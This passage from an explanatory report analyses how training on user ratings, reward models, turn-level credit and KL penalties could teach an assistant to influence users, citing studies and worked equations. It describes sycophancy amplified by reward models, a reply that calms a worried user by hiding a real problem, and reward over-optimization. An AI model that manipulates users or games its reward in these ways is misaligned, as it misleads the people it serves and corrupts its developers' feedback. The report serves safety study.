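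Their equation also applies if the soothing tactic takes the place of the right answer. Then $J=0.82-0.80=0.02$, and the share of replies that use the tactic, $q$, grows at the rate

$$\dot q=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, here about 0.4. Starting from 1% of replies, the tactic spreads about 200 times more slowly than it would with a perfect grader that rewarded the tactic and nothing else. Because of the factor $q^2$, a tactic that starts in 0.1% of replies gains ground a hundred times more slowly again. But the rate never reaches zero or changes sign.

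This is a good answer to the claim that noise itself prevents learning, but a weaker one to the claim that ordinary training runs are too short. The equation describes the average path of training, without the random variation of individual updates, and assumes that every response gets a score. It shows that the incentive is revealed, but the model will learn to act on it only if the run lasts long enough.

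How long training needs to run depends partly on how much the model has to learn. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a model with 7 billion parameters and added 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes in total). Training those numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 76% to 91%, while training them to imitate written solutions raised it only to 83%.

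Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how each method separates signal from noise. Nothing in a written solution shows which of its features matter, so the model has to learn them all. In reinforcement learning, only the features that help earn the reward correlate with it. As the model produces fresh answers, their effects add up while those of other features cancel out, so the signal is clean, though sparse.

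The run scored about 90,000 answers, which provided at most 90,000 bits of information, and the change that produced most of the improvement fitted into 208 bits. The model could presumably do most of the maths already and needed only a small change to do it reliably. Soothing a user is plausibly similar, because an assistant trained on millions of consoling messages can already console and would only have to learn to do it more often.

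The worked example is consistent with this. Each rated conversation that shows the tactic provides on average about 0.002 bits of evidence that the tactic raises ratings to 82% rather than leaving them at 80%. The 3,100 such conversations together provide about 6 bits, a small amount of evidence spread over 31 million conversations.

The comparison with maths makes the case for learning look stronger than it is, though. In the maths training, an exact check marked all 90,000 answers, and a right answer always earned the reward. Users rate few conversations, and most users who would give a soothing reply a thumbs-up would give a candid one a thumbs-up too. Morris and colleagues also mention that the first stage of training for this family of models may have included similar problems, which would make the change needed unusually small.

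### Noise in real feedback

The example treats ratings as random but honest votes. Real feedback is messier and isn't always rare. Liu and colleagues searched their chat logs for feedback that users give in passing, such as "Great job!" or a request to label an axis that the assistant forgot. They marked every user message in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, most of it negative.

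If half of all conversations yielded a verdict as reliable as a thumbs-up, the worked example would need about 630,000 conversations instead of 31 million, which is within reach of a small service. But someone or something has to recognize the feedback. When Liu and colleagues used a language model for this, 61% of the messages it picked out contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages with feedback. Such mistakes shrink the apparent lift, and shrinking it by some factor multiplies the data needed by the square of that factor.

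They also trained two models with 7 billion parameters on whether the feedback was positive or negative, using the method that Williams and colleagues used with simulated users. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, one model's score rose from −19 to 12 with feedback from WildChat but hardly changed with feedback from LMSYS. The other model's score fell from 26 to 24 with feedback from WildChat and to 21 with feedback from LMSYS.

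Part of the trouble was that messages leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues found on inspection that users tended to praise the assistant for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get round the model's safety training and used praise as encouragement.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is hard to use. They took 1,000 real complaints and had models revise the answers that prompted them, with and without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, compared with 53% and 26% for a small model. They then took the cases in which only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked another language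 model which revision was better. It chose the one that had fixed the problem in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

So feedback may have looked useless partly because language models did the marking, as they did on both benchmarks Liu and colleagues used. The figures for real complaints are rough, since human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed. A written complaint also includes what went wrong, which a thumbs-down does not, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn much from a bare rating.

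A model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used as a filter classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. For a policy that serves everybody, most of this personal feedback is noise and will cancel out.

Praise for giving in to improper requests will not average out across ratings, because it pushes the same way every time. A developer who wants to measure quality may reasonably call such feedback noisy, but it is a fairly consistent measure of what pleases users, and training follows whatever is consistent. The findings of Liu and colleagues therefore help the sceptic less than their paper's title suggests. They show that user feedback is a poor guide to good answers, which is what the worry about influence assumes.

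### Long plans and easier gains

The replies to the sceptic work best for a tactic that fits into a single message. Other plans might take five steps over a conversation, such as winning the user's trust, learning what worries them, playing down other sources of advice, offering reassurance and finally asking whether it helped. If the assistant takes each step with a probability of 10%, it completes the plan in one conversation out of 100,000. With a lift of 2 points and ratings on 1% of conversations, detecting the benefit would take about 31 billion conversations. The imaginary service with 100 million conversations a day would need ten months to reach that number, and by then its developer would probably have replaced the model.

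This assumes that the plan doesn't raise ratings until it is complete, but some plans raise them earlier. If winning trust raises ratings a little on its own, training can teach that step first, and the policy will already take it when training gets to the later steps. The bound that Fu and colleagues derived does not apply to such a plan, but it does apply to one whose early steps leave ratings unchanged or lower them, like the first nudge that annoyed Diana.

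The other weak point is that the soothing tactic competes with other ways to raise ratings. Suppose clearer explanations would raise positive ratings by 5 points in half of all conversations. By the same formula, that effect would show up after about 100,000 conversations, while the soothing tactic's would take some three hundred times as many. If training stops when ratings level off or the budget runs out, the model may have learned to explain clearly but hardly begun to learn to soothe.

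Theory gives a reason to expect something similar when several kinds of response to the same prompt earn equal rewards. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, the kind that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others. A candid reply that starts at 60% of responses would displace an equally popular soothing reply that starts at 1%.

But soothing and explaining don't always compete. An assistant can do both in one reply, and then neither reduces the gain from the other. Once training has made the easy improvements, only the small ones are left to learn. Competition therefore protects users best in short training runs on a model that still has many ordinary faults, and less well in a mature product that its developer keeps retraining on fresh feedback.

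## How reward models and turn-by-turn scores strengthen a weak signal

The estimate of 31 million conversations assumes that a model learns about a tactic only from conversations that users rate. But developers often train a reward model on the ratings, as Meta did with hearts, and use it to score every response the policy produces. When a reward covers a whole conversation, they can also divide it among the replies. Both techniques make useful behaviour easier to learn, and they can also make it easier for the policy to learn to influence users.

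### What pooling does to the noise

Suppose a service has 3,100 rated conversations in which the assistant soothed a worried user, and soothing raises the share of positive ratings from 80% to 82%. A reward model trained on all the service's ratings could estimate that lift with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{3{,}100}}\approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 percentage points. It starts out as a language model, so it can already recognize soothing in a conversation about a café and in one about a divorce, and ratings from both support the same estimate. From then on it adds about 0.02 to the score of every soothing reply. The developer can generate and score as many replies as the budget allows without asking another user for a rating.

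The scores are also less noisy than the ratings. A user rates a single reply, and the rating also depends on the topic and the user's mood that day. A reward model can score four replies to the same message, so neither affects the comparison. The ratings in this example have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the scores for replies to one message have a standard deviation of 0.05, the lift of 0.02 is 40% of a standard deviation instead of 5%. In the growth equation that Rad and colleagues derived, soothing would then spread eight times as fast.

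Pooling can't add information about users that the ratings didn't contain. Errors in separate ratings tend to cancel, but a fixed reward model repeats its error every time it scores a soothing reply. If a small service had only a hundred rated examples of soothing, its estimate of the lift would have a standard error of 4 points and would have the wrong sign about three times in ten. Careful training may keep such a poorly supported estimate close to zero. Otherwise, the policy will still learn to soothe either more or less often, but the direction will be unreliable.

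### What a reward model misses and what it picks up

A reward model can't learn the effect of something that never varies. If an assistant consoles every grieving user, the ratings don't show what users would have thought of a reply without consolation. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Iterative Policy Optimization* for a policy that nearly always gives the same kind of answer. They suggest collecting more varied data by prompting the policy to change its tone, length or use of emoji.

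A reward model that predicts only the rating of the current reply misses later effects too.

The opposite problem is that a reward model can pick up features that users never wanted. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, start from two facts about standard training: the policy itself writes the responses that people compare, and a comparison records which response won but not why. The reward model $r$ learns by minimizing

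$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. Suppose a response gets $a$ points for being clear and $b$ points for being soothing. If every winner is both and every loser is neither, the difference is always $a+b$. Giving two points for clarity and none for soothing then fits the data exactly as well as the reverse.

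To test this, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its responses were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't. Another language model ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance.

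Given pairs of responses with similar content, the language model that did the ranking chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to 100%. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses also amplified nine other biases, including sexism and the promotion of particular brands.

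The calculation of 31 million conversations leaves out this route. If an assistant's soothing replies are also its clearest, a reward model may favour soothing even though soothing itself leaves ratings unchanged or lowers them. The assistant would then influence its users even though influencing them had not improved its ratings.

Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that whether this happens in ordinary training is an open question, because they deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model. When they made the two kinds of response equally good, the bias did not grow. But a slight difference in quality was enough to make it grow. Choosing the best of 16 responses then raised the share with the word from 11% to 33%. The bias also grew when 5% of the pairs in an otherwise ordinary dataset favoured the word. When they used the biased data to train two models without the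 built-in habit, the effect was much smaller, with the word rising from 10% to 21% of responses in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

Existing remedies reduce the gain in quality. With two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, the word appeared in 59% and 67% of the trained policies' responses, compared with 100% under a third design. But those two policies improved much less than the third. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons slowed the growth of the word by the fourth and fifth rounds. By then, both responses in most new pairs contained the word, so responses with it were no more likely to win. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

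### Predicting how the conversation will end

Several newer methods deal with rewards that arrive late in a conversation. They matter here because they might also make it easier for models to learn to influence users. None of their results shows harmful influence by itself, since the developers wanted better negotiators, supporters and helpers and trained them almost entirely with simulated users.

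Jiang and colleagues change what the reward model predicts. They deploy a policy $\pi$, record whole conversations with their outcomes, and train a model to predict the rewards still to come after each reply:

$$Q^\pi(x_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,x_t,y_t\Big].$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ turns later, and the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary training on single replies then uses $Q^\pi$ as its reward model, and the developer deploys the new policy to collect the next batch. They prove that the new policy will do at least as well as the old one over whole conversations if, at every point in a conversation, its replies have at least as high an average $Q^\pi$ as the old policy's.

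Scoring one reply at a time therefore no longer implies a horizon of zero. If the reward model predicts the final thumbs-up, the reply that soothes the café owner earns credit for that rating immediately. The developer needs no simulated user during training, and Jiang and colleagues describe using the method on live deployments with outcomes such as purchases. Of the methods in this section, this one removes the obstacle of delayed reward most directly.

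They tested it on six negotiation games between language models, where the score depended on the deal and how quickly the two sides reached it. Four rounds of 400 conversations raised the average score across the games from 0.47 to 0.62. Training that ignored later turns reached 0.56, so looking ahead wasn't necessary for much of the gain. In two of the games, the policy also learned to reveal its own priorities less often and make more use of what its partner had revealed, though neither tactic was rewarded separately.

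Those 1,600 conversations are far fewer than 31 million, but every negotiation had an exact score, the tactics made a large difference, and the partner was always the same language model. With real users, the model of $Q^\pi$ would still have to learn from rare and noisy ratings.

The method does not make the signal from long plans detectable either. Completing the five-step plan for winning a user's trust raises the chance of a positive rating by 2 percentage points, and the assistant has a 10% chance of taking each step. Taking the first step raises the chance of a positive rating by only $0.02\times0.1^4$, or two in a million, because the current policy will probably not complete the rest. A reward model could not detect so small an effect with any realistic amount of feedback.

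### Dividing the reward among the turns

Another approach is to give each turn its own share of the reward. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built eight tasks in which an assistant interacts with a simulated user, such as planning a trip or guessing what the user is thinking of. The assistant gets a reward whenever it makes progress. A good clarifying question may get no reward even if it makes a later success possible. Training on the raw turn rewards collapsed because so many turns received zero.

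One remedy is *reward-to-go*, which credits each turn with its own reward and the discounted rewards that follow:

$$\tilde r_t=\sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}r_j.$$

With $\gamma=0.8$, three turns that earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1 receive credits of 0.64, 0.8 and 1. Qian and colleagues compared this with giving every turn equal credit. Separately, they scored the whole conversation either by adding up its rewards or by giving more weight to early ones.

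For a model with 8 billion parameters, equal credit with extra weight on early progress gave the best average score, 0.565. Using reward-to-go for the turns gave 0.554, and equal credit with a plain sum gave 0.508. The choice of score for the whole conversation mattered more than how finely that score was divided among the turns. The researchers explain that reward-to-go assumes the turns closest to a reward contributed most, which is often wrong.

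Turn-by-turn credit does little to single out a soothing reply early in a conversation. If the only reward is a thumbs-up at turn six, reward-to-go with $\gamma=0.8$ gives turn two about 41% of it, whether the assistant soothed the user there or corrected a typo. Turn-by-turn credit makes influence much easier to learn only if something at that turn shows that the influence worked.

### Rewarding the change itself

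One of the eight tasks, PersuadeGym, supplies such a signal. A language model plays a user who starts out strongly agreeing with a controversial claim, and the assistant argues against it. After each argument, the simulated user reports its position on a seven-level scale. The reward is the number of levels the user has moved towards disagreement, divided by six. This directly rewards influencing the user, since it depends on the change in belief and not on whether the argument was sound.

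The gains were modest. An untrained model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.40, and versions trained under the four reward schemes scored between 0.45 and 0.58. The test had only 42 cases, and the models trained on four other tasks at the same time.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, reward a change in emotional state, with the benign aim of supporting people in distress. A language model plays the distressed user, and another judges after each reply how far the user still is from feeling understood, comforted and able to act. These three remaining needs form a point $(x,y,z)$, and zero on all three means that the user needs no more support. The reward for a reply is the distance it removes:

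$$r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t,\qquad \phi_t=\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}.$$

The intermediate distances cancel when summed over a conversation, leaving $\phi_0-\phi_T$, the total change in the user. MICA credits each reply partly for its immediate effect and partly for the discounted progress that follows. The table shows results on a benchmark of long support conversations for MICA and for a standard method that used the same judge's scores but gave every reply in a conversation the same credit.

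| Model | Before training | Same credit for every reply | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

Turn-by-turn credit more than tripled the improvement for three of the four models. This is good evidence that models can learn to shift a simulated user's state quickly when the shift is measured at every turn. Because the method measures the shift directly instead of through a later rating, it avoids most of the noise that the sceptic's argument depends on.

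The benefit to the user depends on the judge. Because one of the three needs concerns being able to act, empty comfort shouldn't get a full score. But if the judge doesn't detect that the café owner's worry about her location is justified, a reply that calms her by hiding the problem may score as high as one that helps her solve it. Giving more weight to later progress also lengthened conversations from about 27 turns to 32. Zhang and colleagues consider this desirable in emotional support, but it would also suit a developer who wanted more engagement.

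The main obstacle to doing this with real users is measurement. Zhang and colleagues call the need for such dense feedback a key limitation because it is hard to obtain in many real settings. A developer could have a language model estimate each user's mood from their messages, but errors in those estimates would become part of the reward.

### Learned users and feedback in words

Simulated users can give feedback at every turn if they behave enough like people. Ordinary AI assistants simulate users poorly because they are too cooperative. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that one assistant completed 64% of a set of customer-service tasks with real users but at least 82% when leading commercial models played the users.

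Their alternative is a model trained specifically to play users. It was trained on 21 million examples drawn from human conversations with assistants, and on 2,155 conversations in which people also reported what they were thinking. Further training taught it 13 awkward habits, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned. Before each message, it produces a thought that the assistant doesn't see.

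Phan and colleagues used this simulator to train an assistant on the tasks from UserRL, then tested it with nine other simulated users. The average score was 26.1 when GPT-5.5 had played the user in training and 29.5 when the new simulator had. Adding coaching notes raised it to 31.1. To write a note, another model reads the conversation, the simulated user's private thought and their next message, and describes how the assistant could have replied better. A copy of the assistant then rereads its reply with the note in view, and each fragment of the reply gets the weight

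$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi(\text{fragment}\mid\text{history, note})-\log\pi(\text{fragment}\mid\text{history})]\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights differ. Training strengthens the fragments that look better in the light of the note. In this way a few sentences of feedback produce a signal for every fragment, even when all the conversations in a batch earned the same reward.

This could make influence easier to learn, because a note can draw on what the user was thinking as well as whether they were pleased. An assistant that knew the café owner was secretly hoping for permission to stop worrying would be better able to address or exploit the worry.

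The persuasion task suggests that such lessons may not carry over from one simulated user to others, or perhaps to people. Compared with the untrained assistant, the coached one was more persuasive with five of the simulated users and less persuasive with three. The assistant's score out of 100 rose from 46 to 66 with one user and fell from 55 to 28 with another. The ninth user refused to play the part, so its scores of zero don't measure persuasion.

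Developers can also give feedback in words. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a coding assistant whose runs could extend over hundreds of thousands of fragments of text. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, that one mistake in hundreds of steps barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a reminder of the available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's output probabilities. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to move towards those probabilities without the hint. Cursor used this method for both code and communication style, but did not separately report how much it helped.

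This method solves credit assignment by having someone point to the turn that matters. It doesn't search for whatever pleases users, so it creates no new incentive to influence them unless the hints are written to win approval. A developer could even use it to discourage influence, by marking the reply that soothed the café owner and inserting a hint to answer her question about passing trade.

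## How far training moves the model, and what a KL penalty prevents

A reward model can score every soothing reply slightly higher, but the assistant's behaviour also depends on how far training moves it from its starting model. The sceptic's third claim was that the KL penalty prevents it from moving far enough. A short formula gives how much change the penalty allows.

### The starting model, reweighted

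For a given conversation $x$, starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and penalty coefficient $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, which Lambert derives step by step, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reply's reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. It is the best policy because the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

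Suppose the replies to a worried user either use the soothing tactic or don't, and using it adds $\Delta$ to the score. If the starting model uses it with probability $q_0$ and the trained policy with probability $q$, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

If the reward is the probability of a thumbs-up, the tactic in the earlier examples adds 0.02 to it. With $\beta=0.05$ and $q_0=1\%$, this multiplies the odds of the tactic by $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$ and raises its share of replies to about 1.5%. An advantage of 0.34 would multiply the odds by about 900 and raise the share to 90%. The table gives the share for other penalties and advantages.

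| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Advantage 0.02 | Advantage 0.10 | Advantage 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 6.9% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

The small advantage supports the sceptic's view, since few users would notice a tactic rising from 1% to 1.5% of replies. The large advantage can't be typical when 80% of ratings are already positive, but it is possible where a candid reply would get unusually poor ratings, for example from a user who wanted agreement.

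The effect of the coefficient $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged. Many recipes divide each score by the standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt, including the recipe for the reasoning stage in *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the Chinese model of that name. If that standard deviation is 0.05, as in the earlier reward-model example, dividing by it has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0025. As long as the standard deviation stays the same, a raw-score advantage of 0.02 then multiplies the odds of soothing by about 3,000, raising its share from 1% to 97%.

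Coefficients near 0.05 do occur in practice. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tried 0.04, a former setting of the TRL training library, with the GRPO algorithm, whose standard form rescales scores in this way. On maths problems, the stronger penalty delayed training collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's proposed method.

### No threshold below which nothing is learned

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generalize this to any behaviour. Let $g(x,y)$ measure how strongly a reply shows the behaviour. Then

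$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

(They write $\beta$ for the inverse of the coefficient used here.) The covariance is taken over the starting model's replies. If replies that show the behaviour tend to have a high exponentiated reward, training makes the behaviour more common.

With a strong penalty, the right-hand side is close to $\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)/\beta$. For a tactic that a reply either uses or doesn't, this is

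$$q-q_0\approx q_0(1-q_0)\,\frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

Doubling the penalty therefore roughly halves the change, and no finite penalty reduces it to zero. In the example, a tenfold increase in the penalty still leaves the soothing tactic at 1.04% instead of 1%. A sceptic could argue that such a change is too small to matter, or that noise will hide it in a run of ordinary length, but the penalty does not prevent it. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact solution, so the result shows where training is heading, but not where a given run will end.

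The factor $q_0(1-q_0)$ also matters because if the starting model nearly always corrects a certain mistake, training has almost no agreement to amplify, at least while the penalty is strong.

With a weaker penalty, average rewards no longer determine the direction of the change. Suppose agreeing replies always score 1, and candid replies score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 3. Agreement has the higher average. With $\beta=1$, agreeing replies get a multiplier of 2.7 and candid ones an average multiplier of 1.2, so agreement becomes more common. With $\beta=0.2$, the multipliers are about 150 and 33,000, so candour becomes more common because of its few high-scoring replies. Shapira and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that stronger optimization can reverse the direction. The reversal can equally be bad for the user, if a few flattering replies earn exceptional scores.

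### Choosing the best of several replies

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy on it, by generating $N$ replies, scoring them all and keeping the best. This is *best-of-$N$* selection. Let $U$ be a reply's rank among the starting model's replies, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Selection multiplies the probability of a reply by $N U^{N-1}$ when there are no ties, so it changes the average of $g$ by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,U^{N-1})$, as Shapira and colleagues show. Integrating the logarithm of the same multiplier gives the KL divergence:

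$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Ties make it smaller. Because the multiplier never exceeds $N$, best-of-$N$ cannot make any tactic more than $N$ times as common. The table shows the largest increase possible for a tactic that starts at 1%, which happens when replies with the tactic always score highest.

| $N$ | KL divergence in nats | Largest possible share of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
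| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% |

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken belief. In one, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored all the replies.

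On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. This share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant's answer. On most prompts, replies that corrected the user scored higher, so optimization should make the assistant more accurate there. Part of the score gap may come from style, since the instruction to be supportive may have made replies more encouraging and less hedged.

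They then applied best-of-$N$ to a different model, separately for the two groups of prompts. As $N$ grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less often where it had favoured correction. The same model was also more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of the reward from other effects of training, but the best-of-$N$ result can, because selection leaves the model unchanged.

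The result also helps to interpret the experiment by Sharma, McCain and colleagues in which choosing the reply that a reward model scored highest out of 32 hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. If such replies were rare, this selection could have made them many times more common, so the covariance must have been close to zero for that reward model and those prompts.

Both tests by Shapira and colleagues concern tailoring. Their theorem also covers influence, since $g$ can be any property of a reply, but they did not measure whether replies that change users score higher. They conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as real users do, because raters favour replies that match their own beliefs.

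### What an average hides

Developers track the KL divergence during training, and an unusually large value can indicate a broken model. But an average over all prompts is a poor guard against a behaviour that appears on only a few of them. Raising a tactic from 1% to 90% of replies costs at least

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.01}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.99}\approx3.8\ \text{nats}$$

on the prompts where it happens. If these are 2% of all prompts, the average is about 0.08 nats, an eighth of what best-of-4 selection costs when applied to every prompt. A limit on the average that leaves room for any useful training would therefore leave room for this too. Two per cent was also the share of gameable users in one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

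With a KL penalty, unlike a limit on average KL, the rarity of the affected prompts doesn't change whether the tactic's gain in reward exceeds its penalty, because both arise only on those prompts. With an advantage of 0.34 and $\beta=0.05$, the tactic raises average reward on those prompts by about 0.30 and the penalty subtracts 0.19, whether they make up 2% of all prompts or 100%.

The same dilution happens within a conversation. The KL divergence for a whole conversation is the sum of the divergences at each turn:

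$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{conversation})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)\Big].$$

The average is over conversations with the trained policy. The user's messages add nothing to the sum, because the user responds to a given history the same way, whichever model produced it. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses such a sum for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how common implementations divide it further, applying the penalty to each fragment of text and the reward at the end of the reply.

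A change confined to one place therefore adds little to the total KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues this for maths training in which a model earns reward when its final answer matches the majority of its own answers. The model incurs a smaller penalty by changing only the few fragments that state the answer than by changing the reasoning before them. In a conversation with twenty replies, soothing the user in one reply adds 3.8 nats of KL divergence to that reply and need not add any to the others. If this happens with 2% of users, the average over all replies to all users is 0.004 nats per reply.

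A KL penalty with $\beta=0.05$ is a serious obstacle to elaborate strategies that are foreign to the starting model, but a much weaker one to a habit that the model already shows now and then. The starting model takes each step of the five-step plan to win a user's trust with a probability of 10%, so it completes the plan in 0.001% of conversations. A model that completed the plan every time would have a KL divergence of $\log 100{,}000\approx11.5$ nats from the starting model, which would subtract 0.58 from the reward. Even if the plan raised the chance of a thumbs-up by 20 percentage points, training would increase its frequency to only about 0.05% of conversations.

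### Over-optimization

Developers adopted the penalty mainly to deal with errors in reward models. The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which Lambert summarizes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. Having people judge every version of a policy would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the smaller models alone.

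The small models' scores kept climbing, but the gold score rose, levelled off and fell, a pattern called *over-optimization*. With larger reward models, the fall came later and was gentler. Reinforcement learning also used roughly ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-$N$, so the same number of nats doesn't mean the same amount of useful optimization in both methods.

Influence may not show up in such an experiment, because the gold score represents the judgment that the assistant changes. Both curves would rise, so a developer watching for a gap between them would not notice a problem.

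Later work found a case in which the penalty fails even as a remedy for reward errors. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a reply that the reward model wrongly scores 1,000 points too high. A policy that gives this reply once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about one point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, a policy can earn arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the starting model. They found that errors in the reward models they examined were consistent with light tails, for which this problem doesn't arise.

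A reward that predicts the probability of a thumbs-up lies between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed. Raw reward-model scores have no such bound. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". With either kind of reward, the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward by limiting how far the policy can move, but it doesn't correct the reward.

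### Recipes that weaken or drop the penalty

In 2025, many developers of reasoning models stopped using the KL penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several training recipes that performed well without it, and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and also improved substantially. The developers of Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty held the policy so close to the starting model that progress on a maths competition stalled.

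*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that when a model is trained on answers that a program can check, any fixed limit on how far its language may drift from human language also limits the reward it can reach.

More recent recipes vary in what they do:

- *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open family of models, drops the penalty in reinforcement learning that covers general chat as well as maths and code.
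- *GLM-5* drops it for reasoning, to speed up improvement. A later stage for general behaviour combines several kinds of reward.
- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it but changes its strength from one domain to another, with little or none for mathematics. The same stage of training covers reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains more than ten specialist models and then merges them by minimizing the KL divergence between the final model and the specialists.

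In the last of these recipes, the KL term no longer keeps the final model near its starting point. If a specialist model had learned to soothe users during its own reinforcement learning, merging would pass that behavior to the final model.

This trend applies less to training on user feedback. Lambert explains that developers dropped the penalty as training runs grew longer and rewards became harder to exploit, but user feedback is much easier to exploit than a program that checks maths answers. Most implementations of training on human feedback still used the penalty in 2026. Developers also have a practical reason to keep it, because it can protect a model's other abilities. When *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on a chat reward without a penalty, its chat scores rose strongly but its maths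 got much worse. The paper's own variant of the penalty preserved much more of the model's maths ability while letting chat scores rise about as far as they had without one. That variant would do little, however, to stop a chat reward from teaching a model to influence users.

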